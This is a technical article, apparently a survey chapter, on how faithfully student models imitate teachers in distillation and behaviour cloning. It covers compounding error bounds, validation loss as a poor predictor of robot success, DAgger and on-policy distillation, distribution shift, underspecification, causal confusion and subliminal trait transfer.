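Suppose that teacher and student each give one definite output in any context, and that at every step they disagree with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever happened before. The student then stays on the teacher's path for $H$ steps with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With a disagreement of 0.1 percent per step and 1,000 steps, this is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. Other rates and lengths give these shares of rollouts that stay on the path:

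| Disagreement per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To keep 95 percent of 1,000-step rollouts on the path, the disagreement rate would have to be no more than about 1 in 19,500. Even a perfect score on 10,000 held-out contexts does not establish a rate that low. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and the student would then leave the path in 26 percent of rollouts.

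The calculation treats disagreements at different steps as independent. The same average of 0.1 percent could come from one disagreement in every 1,000-step rollout, in which case no rollout would stay on the path, or from disagreement at every step of one rollout in a thousand, in which case 99.9 percent would. To check, a developer can group the held-out contexts by episode and measure the share of episodes in which the student agrees at every step. Teacher and student meet the same contexts until their first disagreement, so this share also estimates how many of the student's own rollouts will stay on the path. But the held-out episodes don't show what the student does after leaving the path.

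### The quadratic bound

Some departures cost little, for example when a robot reaches for a cup by a slightly different route. Ross and Bagnell's well-known bound from 2010 allows for the worst case. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point. A student that first disagrees at step $t$ can lose at most all the points still to come, $H-t+1$ of them. If $J$ is the expected total, adding up the steps gives

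$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

A student that disagrees with its teacher 0.1 percent of the time can lose about 5 of 100 points in a 100-step rollout. In a rollout ten times as long, it can lose a hundred times as much, about 500 of 1,000 points.

In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement on the teacher's contexts, which a held-out score measures. The student may behave arbitrarily badly in all other contexts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, because Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem where it occurs. If a rollout earns a single score of at most 1, like a mathematics answer marked right or wrong, the bound becomes $\varepsilon H$. With 0.1 percent disagreement over 1,000 steps, the bound equals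 1, so it doesn't rule out any outcome.

### Long rollouts without extra demonstrations

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a sign that learning from recorded demonstrations needs far more data as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues proved that this need not be so when the student trains with the log loss, the usual loss for language models. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrated rollouts, $R$ the largest total reward of a rollout, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate students that training can choose from. For a teacher with one definite output per context, the chosen student satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

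$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the rollout length $H$ except through $R$, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the student loses at most 1.4 percent of $R$ at any length. If each step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$, which is still much better than growing with $H^2$.

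The proof treats each rollout as one observation. Summing the log loss over a rollout gives the negative log of the probability that the student assigns to all of the teacher's actions in it, so training picks the candidate that gives the complete demonstrations the highest probability. Long rollouts make bad candidates easier to detect. A candidate with an independent 0.1 percent chance of disagreeing with the teacher at each step matches a whole 1,000-step demonstration 37 percent of the time, and all of ten such demonstrations about once in 22,000 tries.

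This result concerns how many demonstrations training needs, and it does not contradict the compounding calculation. In effect, the per-step disagreement has to fall as rollouts get longer. A student with a measured disagreement of 0.1 percent on held-out contexts may still diverge from the teacher in most long rollouts.

The result also assumes that one of the candidates equals the teacher and that the student uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Distillation often breaks the first assumption, because the student is smaller than its teacher. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work that found an information bottleneck for learning from fixed demonstrations in this case, even for single-step rollouts. If the teacher's outputs are random, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

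Foster and colleagues varied the rollout length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking robot and from 50 to 300 for an Atari game. The student's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with length. They also proved that, under their assumptions, consulting the teacher during training cannot in general improve on demonstrations. But they accepted that consulting it probably helps in practice, for reasons the theory leaves out.

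### When the teacher makes random slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proposed one such reason. In its model, the available teacher usually follows a good "clean" teacher, but at each step its output has probability $\eta$ of coming from a noise distribution instead. The student has to do as well as the clean teacher.

The number of demonstrations needed to learn from recorded rollouts alone grows roughly like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, the inverse of the chance that a rollout contains no slip. With 1 percent noise, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the student can query the noisy teacher in contexts from its own rollouts, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the rollout length, and under further conditions doesn't depend on length. This is because a slip in a recorded rollout changes every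 later context, while a slip in the teacher's answer to a query affects only that answer.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a 20 percent chance of corruption at each step, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampling at a temperature of 4. On both tasks, students that queried the teacher did much better than those trained on recorded answers. With clean teachers, the two methods performed about equally well.

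The difficulty of faithful imitation depends on which teacher the student has to match. The exponential scaling applies to recovering the clean teacher from noisy records. A student that only has to copy the noisy teacher, including its mistakes, can learn from demonstrations at the rate that Foster and colleagues derived for random outputs.

### Smooth validation loss and unstable rollouts

Theory leaves open whether a student with a low validation loss will do well in practice. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) made imitation as easy as they could. The teacher was a neural network that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers recorded 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps each and trained a student from a class of networks that included the teacher. The teacher and the simulated physics were both deterministic.

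In experiments by Block and colleagues, the validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in full rollouts swung sharply between checkpoints, even those only one weight update apart. The reward also changed erratically when they moved a good checkpoint's weights slightly in directions that training might have taken, although the validation loss changed gradually. The swings persisted when they used fresh demonstrations at every training step, so overfitting was not the cause.

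They traced the swings to the randomness of training on small batches. Each update shifts the student's outputs a little, and the walker's movement can magnify the shift. An error that grows by 1 percent per step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, but it barely affects the loss on single steps. Changing the network's size or adding standard regularisation did not help. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but slowed training.

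The cheapest remedy was weight averaging. The developer keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the student's weights $\theta$,

$$\bar\theta_t = \gamma\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_t$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and uses the averaged weights in place of the latest ones. This greatly reduced the swings across tasks and network designs at almost no cost. It removes an accident of training that early stopping on validation loss could not have detected.

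Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed how the same output errors can have different consequences on different robots. Many robot policies output a target position, and a simple controller then drives the joint towards it. In the simplest version of Seo's model, the variance of the joint's position error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \alpha}{2\beta}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the size of the student's output errors, $\alpha$ the stiffness of the controller and $\beta$ its damping. Take one setup with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\alpha/\beta = 4$, and another with $\sigma^2 = 1.5$ and $\alpha/\beta = 1$. The second has a 50 percent higher validation loss, but its position variance is 0.75 instead of 2. Validation loss therefore cannot rank setups with different controllers. The formula assumes independent errors and small deviations from the teacher's path, so it does not describe a robot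 that has dropped its object.

### Choosing robot checkpoints by validation loss

Robomimic, a 2021 study of robots that learn from human demonstrations, found that the policy with the lowest validation loss was 50 to 100 percent worse than the best policy among all the checkpoints, according to Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024). Some of that gap may be luck, because the best of many checkpoints can score well partly by chance.

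Hugging Face ran simulation experiments on two tasks, with three training runs per task, and tested selected checkpoints in 500 episodes each. In the first task, which was to push a T-shaped block into place, the validation loss more than doubled between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, while the success rate rose from 40 to 63 percent. By 90,000 steps, the validation loss had fallen and the success rate had dropped to 51 percent. In the second task, one robot arm passed a cube to another. Between 30,000 and 100,000 steps, the success rate rose from 53 to 62 percent, while the validation loss fell by only 2 percent.

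*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports the largest test on a physical robot. A person steered a low-cost arm to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 of these demonstrations, held out another 25, and compared the held-out scores of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 rollouts on the arm. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained models. To score all four on the same scale, Cowling measured action error, the average distance between the policy's joint movements and the demonstrator's.

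Within each kind of policy, lower held-out error went with more success, but this was almost entirely because both improved with more demonstrations. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success:

| Policy | Held-out error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
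| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points. Even an informative score would correlate poorly with such noisy results.

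Held-out error was a worse predictor of success across different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the original data had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The arm never left its resting position in 96 percent of Diffusion Policy's rollouts and 47 percent of SmolVLA's.

No held-out demonstration can contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The recordings began with short pauses, during which holding still was the correct output, so a policy that tended to stay still scored well on those frames. When Cowling removed the pauses from the data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while its held-out scores became slightly worse. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, which caused part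 of the problem.

Once the arm moved, held-out error was informative about success. Among SmolVLA rollouts that started, the two had a correlation of −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal held-out errors and succeeded in 71 and 73 percent of the rollouts they started. Their overall success rates were 38 and 73 percent, and SmolVLA's failures to start accounted for nearly all of that difference.

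Cowling studied one task on one arm in one laboratory. The ranking of the policies is also partly an artefact, because Cowling computed the error over 100 future steps for ACT but 24 for Diffusion Policy, and errors grow further into the future. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 were compared over the same number of steps. The failure to start is stronger evidence, since it does not depend on how Cowling computed the error.

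The study also explains why a rising validation loss can be misleading for some robot policies. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to restore demonstrated movements that have been corrupted with noise. Their loss measures single restorations at every level of corruption, but the robot carries out the result of a chain of restorations. Over training, the held-out loss of these policies rose to between 2 and 5.3 times its first value, while their action error with 200 demonstrations fell by as much as 29 percent. Early stopping on the loss would have ended every such run at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through. Cowling recommends stopping on action error instead, but the arm ran only final checkpoints, so the study did not test whether success follows action error during training.

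### Scoring the critical moments

Averaging error over all frames gives little weight to the moments that decide whether a task succeeds. If a demonstration has 400 frames and the grasp takes 20, a policy that always closes its gripper in the wrong place may be wrong on only 5 percent of the frames. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a paper by Huang and colleagues that Cowling discusses, measures error only on the task-critical parts of each demonstration, which improved the error's correlation with rollout success.

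The repaired metric still uses the demonstrator's contexts, so it can't measure recovery from a missed grasp. Detecting a policy that never starts requires a different test. Cowling suggests running each policy on the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and checking whether its outputs would move the arm within the first second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts how often the arm starts.

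### Teacher labels on the student's own contexts

A more direct remedy is to ask the teacher what it would do where the student actually ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard method in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a student on the teacher's rollouts.
2. Run the student and record the contexts it meets.
3. Ask the teacher for its output in each of them.
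4. Add these contexts and outputs to the training data, train again, and return to step 2.

Suppose a wrong output loses at most $\mu$ points if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A student that disagrees with the teacher on a share $\varepsilon$ of its own contexts then loses at most $\mu\varepsilon H$ points. With $\mu = 2$, 0.1 percent disagreement and 1,000 steps, that is 2 points, compared with about 500 under the quadratic bound. If a single mistake can lose all the points, as when a robot falls off a table, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and this bound is no better than the quadratic one.

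The rate in this bound is defined on the student's contexts, so the developer has to measure it there. Each checkpoint produces different rollouts, so the developer can't reuse old validation contexts. At each evaluation, the developer runs the current student from held-out starting points and has the teacher label the resulting contexts. This would be tedious for a human teacher, and perhaps impossible in a moving car, but a teacher model can label the contexts at any time.

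On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the teacher computes its probabilities at every position in that answer, and training reduces the divergence between the two. With teacher probabilities $p$, student probabilities $q$ and reverse KL, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

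The student writes the answers, so the loss covers the text that the student will have to continue when it is used. Some developers use forward KL on the same answers. Either way, the student has to write new text throughout training. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from one setup in which a training step took 941 seconds, 697 of them spent generating answers.

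### How reliable the teacher is on student text

DAgger relies on the teacher choosing good actions in the student's contexts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, tested this with two small Qwen models on 500 mathematics problems. The teacher solved 65.3 percent on its own, 62.7 percent when continuing from the first 100 tokens of a student's answer, and only 51.8 percent when continuing from the first 300, close to the student's own 51.0 percent.

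Zhou and colleagues suggest that the teacher stops correcting the student and continues the text in the same way. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that after 300 tokens the student has often made a mistake or chosen a poor approach. In both cases, the teacher's labels are less useful to a developer who wants a better problem-solver, but they still correctly record how the teacher behaves on that text, which is what training a faithful copy requires.

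Their remedy, Early Stopping Rollout, cuts the student's answers short rather than ending training early. The student writes only the first 100 tokens, and the loss covers only those. In the same pair of models, the best checkpoint solved 65.9 percent of problems, compared with 62.4 percent for training on full answers, and a training step took 8 seconds instead of 194. Divergence at later positions also fell by 30 to 40 percent, although the loss did not cover them. With a more distant teacher, training on full answers reduced a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 73.8 percent to 5.4 percent at best, while training on short ones raised it to 75.2 percent. These runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of the first pair's student, full answers did slightly better than short ones.

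In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite result for a student that had only been pretrained. When trained on just the first 100 tokens of each answer, it stopped improving after about 50 steps and scored 23.5 percent on a set of mathematics benchmarks, 6.6 points below the student trained on full answers. Its answers grew to about 20,000 tokens, and 57 percent hit the length limit. A student that never trains on the end of a long answer gets no practice in ending one. Zhou and colleagues' students could already reason and finish their answers, and they trained on 3,200 problems, while Zhang and colleagues used 64,000. These differences may explain the conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues had warned that their method might not suit students that had only been pretrained.

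Zhang and colleagues proposed cutting each answer at a random point and giving later tokens more weight because they appear less often. A position with a one-in-four chance of being kept counts four times as much when it appears. On average, the summed corrections to the student's parameters are then the same as for full answers. The student finished at 29.4 percent, compared with 30.1 percent for full answers, and training was 1.8 times as fast. This is the safer way to shorten training when fidelity matters, because every position in the student's answers can still enter the loss.

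### Students that pass their teacher and fall back

On-policy distillation also raises the question of when to stop training. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students on household tasks in a text game, which require many actions in a row. A small Gemma model started with a success rate of 16.5 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for its much larger teacher. During training, the student rose to 82.8 percent, then fell to 73.7 percent. The same rise and fall appeared in 9 of 11 runs with various forms of the method.

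A task that requires two correct decisions shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher gets each decision right 83 percent of the time, so it succeeds in 68.9 percent of attempts. The student starts at 99 percent on one decision and 10 percent on the other, so it succeeds in 9.9 percent. Imitation moves both figures towards 83 percent, and the student's divergence from the teacher shrinks throughout. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one deteriorates, the student is for a while near 99 percent on the strong decision and 83 percent on the weak one, and succeeds in about 82 percent of attempts. As its accuracy on the strong decision then declines, its success rate falls to the teacher's level.

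Zhong and colleagues chose the speeds in this example for illustration, but they found matching changes in their Qwen student. When the student was near its peak, they identified actions that had led to success despite having low probability under the teacher. Within five updates, the student's average probability for these actions fell from 0.36 to 0.12. The later losses were concentrated in tasks that the teacher usually fails.

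They compared several stopping rules, with success rates averaged over household tasks, online shopping and science experiments:

| Rule | Qwen student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the end | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Stop on reaching the teacher's level | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Stop at the first dip in success during training | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Stop at the first dip on the evaluation tasks | 58.2% | 58.7% |
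| Keep the best checkpoint on the evaluation tasks | 58.2% | 60.3% |

The scores in the last two rows are biased upward, because the same tasks were used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. No single stopping time suited every kind of task. The Gemma student's success rate at examining objects peaked at update 15 and later fell from 74 to 28 percent, while its success rate on heating and cooling tasks peaked at update 30 and did not fall afterwards. Weight averaging barely helped. On the household tasks, the Qwen student finished at 80.9 percent with it and 80.7 percent without it. Averaging smooths out random jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, but this decline was a steady movement towards the teacher.

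The best-performing method, with final averages of 65.7 and 66.2 percent, turns off the teacher's signal for any action in a successful rollout that the teacher rates as less probable than the student does. It also keeps the probability of such actions from falling far below one half. This deliberately preserves disagreements with the teacher. As with the students that trained repeatedly on a few hundred reasoning traces, the checkpoint that solves problems best is not the one that imitates the teacher most faithfully.

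A developer who wants the faithful copy should keep training past the peak and track divergence from the teacher on new rollouts from held-out prompts. This requires both reverse KL, measured on the student's text, and forward KL, measured on the teacher's, because reverse KL can stay low even when the student never gives some of the teacher's answers. If the teacher gives two answers equally often and the student always gives one of them, the reverse KL is only 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite.

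## Contexts that were never sampled

A developer usually has to collect the teacher's outputs before knowing exactly which contexts the student will encounter in use. The argument for faithful imitation depends on those contexts resembling the sampled ones. To see why this matters, suppose one student that sorts photographs matches the teacher on all of them, while another matches it on all except night-time photographs, where it always disagrees. Night-time photographs make up 1 in 100,000 of the sampled contexts.

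About 90 percent of test sets with 10,000 photographs will contain none taken at night, and both students will get a perfect score on them. A training set of 50,000 has a 61 percent chance of containing no night photographs, in which case both students fit the training data equally well. If 5 percent of the photographs in use are taken at night, the flawed student will disagree with the teacher on that 5 percent. The confidence bound on its test score does not cover this change in the share of night photographs.

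### Two bounds on disagreement in use

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of context $x$ under sampling and $q(x)$ its probability in use. Let $d(x)$ be 1 where student and teacher disagree and 0 where they agree. The sampled disagreement is $r_p = \sum_x p(x)\,d(x)$, and the disagreement in use is $r_q = \sum_x q(x)\,d(x)$. If no context is more than $W$ times as probable in use as under sampling, then

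$$r_q = \sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,d(x) \le W\,r_p$$

The other standard bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of contexts. The contexts on which student and teacher disagree are one such set, so

$$r_q \le r_p + \mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

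In the example, night-time photographs are 5,000 times as common in use as in the sample. If the mix of night-time photographs is the same in both, $W$ is 5,000, and the density-ratio bound is 5,000 × 1/100,000, or 5 percent. The flawed student disagrees with the teacher at exactly this rate in use, so no better bound is possible from $W$ and $r_p$ alone.

But the developer doesn't know $r_p$. A perfect score on 10,000 contexts shows only that $r_p$ is probably below 3 in 10,000, and multiplying that by 5,000 gives 150 percent, which rules out nothing. To guarantee less than 1 percent disagreement in use this way, the developer would need about 1.5 million sampled contexts with no disagreements. The total variation bound is much tighter here, at 0.03 percent plus 4.999 percent, or about 5.03 percent.

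In other cases the density-ratio bound is tighter. Suppose half of the sampled contexts become twice as common in use and the other half disappear. After the same perfect score, the density-ratio bound is 0.06 percent and the total variation bound is just over 50 percent. Unlike the total variation bound, the density-ratio bound also holds for KL divergence, but it gives no guarantee if some contexts in use had no chance of appearing in the sample.

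Both bounds require some knowledge of the contexts in use, and for a language model nobody can list the probabilities of future prompts. A developer can still control the ratio $W$ by mixing contexts from actual use into the sample. If they make up one in ten sampled contexts, $W$ is at most 10, and a perfect score on 10,000 contexts limits disagreement in use to 0.3 percent until use changes again.

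### What decides a student's behaviour where there are no data

Suppose the teacher brakes in proportion to $x_1$, the visible danger ahead, and ignores $x_2$, the brightness of a dashboard light. In every sampled context, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. A student that computes $ax_1 + bx_2$ therefore fits the data perfectly whenever $a + b = 1$. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training.

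| Student | Weights before training | Weights after training | Braking when only the light is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, for comparison | | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Started from zero | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Started at random | 0.7 and −0.5 | 1.1 and −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Pretrained on a similar task | 0.9 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Has no input for the light | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four students have zero loss on the training and validation sets. Their initialization, pretraining and architecture determine what they do when the light comes on alone. Early stopping cannot help choose among the students, because the light never comes on alone in the validation contexts either.

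A bias towards simple solutions also affects what a student learns. A weak penalty on the squares of the weights would draw the first three students towards 0.5 and 0.5, the smallest weights that fit. This bias favours the signal that is easiest to read from the input, whether or not the teacher uses it. If the light's signal were ten times as strong as the danger's, a student whose weights started at zero would base 99 percent of its braking on the light.

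### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out score. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. At the peak, 30 percent of the population is infectious with the first pair and about 4.5 percent with the second.

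They then trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored close to 75.9 percent on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

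Disagreement between pairs of networks is more informative about imitation. Two of these classifiers gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary test images and on 51 percent of ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. If one of the 50 were the teacher and another its student, their agreement would be 84 percent on the test set and 49 percent on ObjectNet. The 84 percent is only slightly below the 85.5 percent agreement that Stanton and colleagues measured between an ImageNet student and the teacher it had learned from, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Agreement fell on ObjectNet partly because its images are difficult, and the classifiers got only 26 percent of them right. Larger, pretrained networks disagreed less, on 6 percent of the ordinary images and 25 percent of ObjectNet.

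In one test, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth. Many of the training procedures in the study included early stopping and other standard precautions, but these did not eliminate such differences.

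These networks learned from ordinary labels. A teacher's full probabilities carry more information per image and should rule out more of the possible students, but they constrain a student's outputs only on the images that the teacher labelled.

### Better held-out imitation and worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A student that sees the light can use it to predict continued braking, so it will do well on recordings of the driver. On the road, it may fail to brake because the light comes on only after braking starts. De Haan et al. call this causal misidentification, because the student treats an effect of braking as its cause.

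The idea was tested on simple control tasks and Atari games by letting some students also see the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the students had the same architecture and demonstrations, and all reached almost zero validation error. In Pong, students that saw the previous action had a lower validation loss but earned less reward when they played.

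De Haan and colleagues also reproduce earlier results on driving in a realistic video game, where choosing a student by validation score would have picked the worse driver. A student that saw the car's recent path scored 0.83 on validation, compared with 0.99 for one that did not, where lower is better. But when driving, the student without the history went almost twice as far by the study's distance measure. It also had about half as many collisions and interventions, though these two counts varied a lot between runs.

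The student's own actions cause this shift, as in other failures of imitation over long rollouts. Here, more recordings of the same kind may also fail to reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in nearly all of them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to steer students towards relevant parts of an image, still describes causal confusion as common.

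De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as a remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find the right subset by running the different versions or by asking the expert about contexts where the versions disagree. Their method needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. When the teacher is a model, the developer can also edit a recorded context, for example by switching the light off in the image, and check whether the teacher's output changes.

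### Language models outside their training domains

In 2023, many developers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this approach with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations users had posted online. On 255 held-out prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general subjects, the students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse.

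The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake for accuracy. Imitation did work where the training data covered the task. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained students on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests, performance on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's.

Those base models were weak by current standards, so the results are little evidence of what is possible now. Recent measurements show that the answer depends heavily on how the student and teacher are related. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to compare "same-origin" pairs, where both models descend from the same base model, with "cross-origin" pairs, where they don't. In a typical same-origin pair, the teacher was the student's checkpoint after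 further reinforcement learning.

Students trained only on English mathematics with a same-origin teacher came close to the teacher's scores on Chinese mathematics, chains of linked problems and programming. Students with a teacher of different origin improved mainly on the kind of prompt they had trained on. A 7-billion-parameter student learned much less from a stronger 14-billion-parameter teacher of different origin than from a weaker one of the same origin. With the stronger teacher, it hardly improved on the chained problems.

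Li and colleagues also measured something closer to fidelity, the overlap between the student's and teacher's 16 most probable tokens. During training, this overlap rose markedly for same-origin pairs and stayed flat or fell for cross-origin ones, although both kinds of student were reducing the same divergence from their teachers. Teachers' weaknesses also transferred across domains. One mathematics teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it on mathematics prompts lowered the student's science score.

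In one case, a same-origin teacher assigned to science and instruction-following improved the student's mathematics more than the cross-origin teacher assigned to mathematics did. Increasing the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts then made the student worse at mathematics.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) found weaker transfer in models that read charts. Students trained by on-policy distillation on 300 questions from the ChartQA benchmark scored 0.285 and 0.317 on two other chart benchmarks, up from 0.258 and 0.276. Their teacher scored 0.412 and 0.406, so training closed about a sixth of the gap on the first benchmark and a third on the second. In a run with a larger teacher, the student scored 0.812 on ChartQA against the teacher's 0.858, so a developer who looked only at ChartQA would have seen a small gap.

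*In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that students that did well on mathematics problems like those in their training data also did well on altered versions. This is useful for choosing a teacher, but it concerns the students' accuracy, not their fidelity to the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue random number sequences, and discarded any output that contained anything except numbers. After training on these sequences, a student from the same base model named the owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before. The student became more like its teacher in contexts that no training example resembled.

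They also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when student and teacher start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss $L$, for instance a loss that rewards naming owls. Its weights become $\theta_0 + \epsilon\Delta$, with $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$. On an unrelated context $x$, its outputs change by about $\epsilon J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how each output on $x$ responds to each weight. The student then takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs on $x$ and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by

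$$\eta\,\epsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta$$

and the teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, changes by about

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}\big(\eta\,\epsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta\big) = -\eta\,\epsilon\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2$$

A squared length is never negative, so whatever $x$ is, the step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task. It makes the student better unless $J_x\Delta$ is zero, which would mean that the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on $x$. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that random noise images are effective carriers because they activate every part of the network's internal representation and so overlap with any task.

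The theorem requires identical starting weights and covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that does not guarantee later steps will keep pointing the same way. As the teacher moves further from the starting point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect through a whole training run. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits with its ten ordinary outputs, and trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on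 average across 100 runs, with a range of 26 to 76 percent.

At 78 percent of the training steps, the direction that improved imitation also improved digit reading, though it was almost at right angles to the direction for digit reading itself. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each update, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of guessing, but the imitation loss followed practically the same curve as before. This is close to a real case of the two students in the thought experiment, who score the same on the sampled task but behave very differently elsewhere.

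*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that in language models, shuffling the numbers within a response or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Transfer is strongest between models with the same base. Researchers have also found it between models with different bases, especially when the teacher answers ordinary instructions, but those answers often contain subtle traces of the teacher's preference that a careful reader can find.

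### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which this product can change the matrix.

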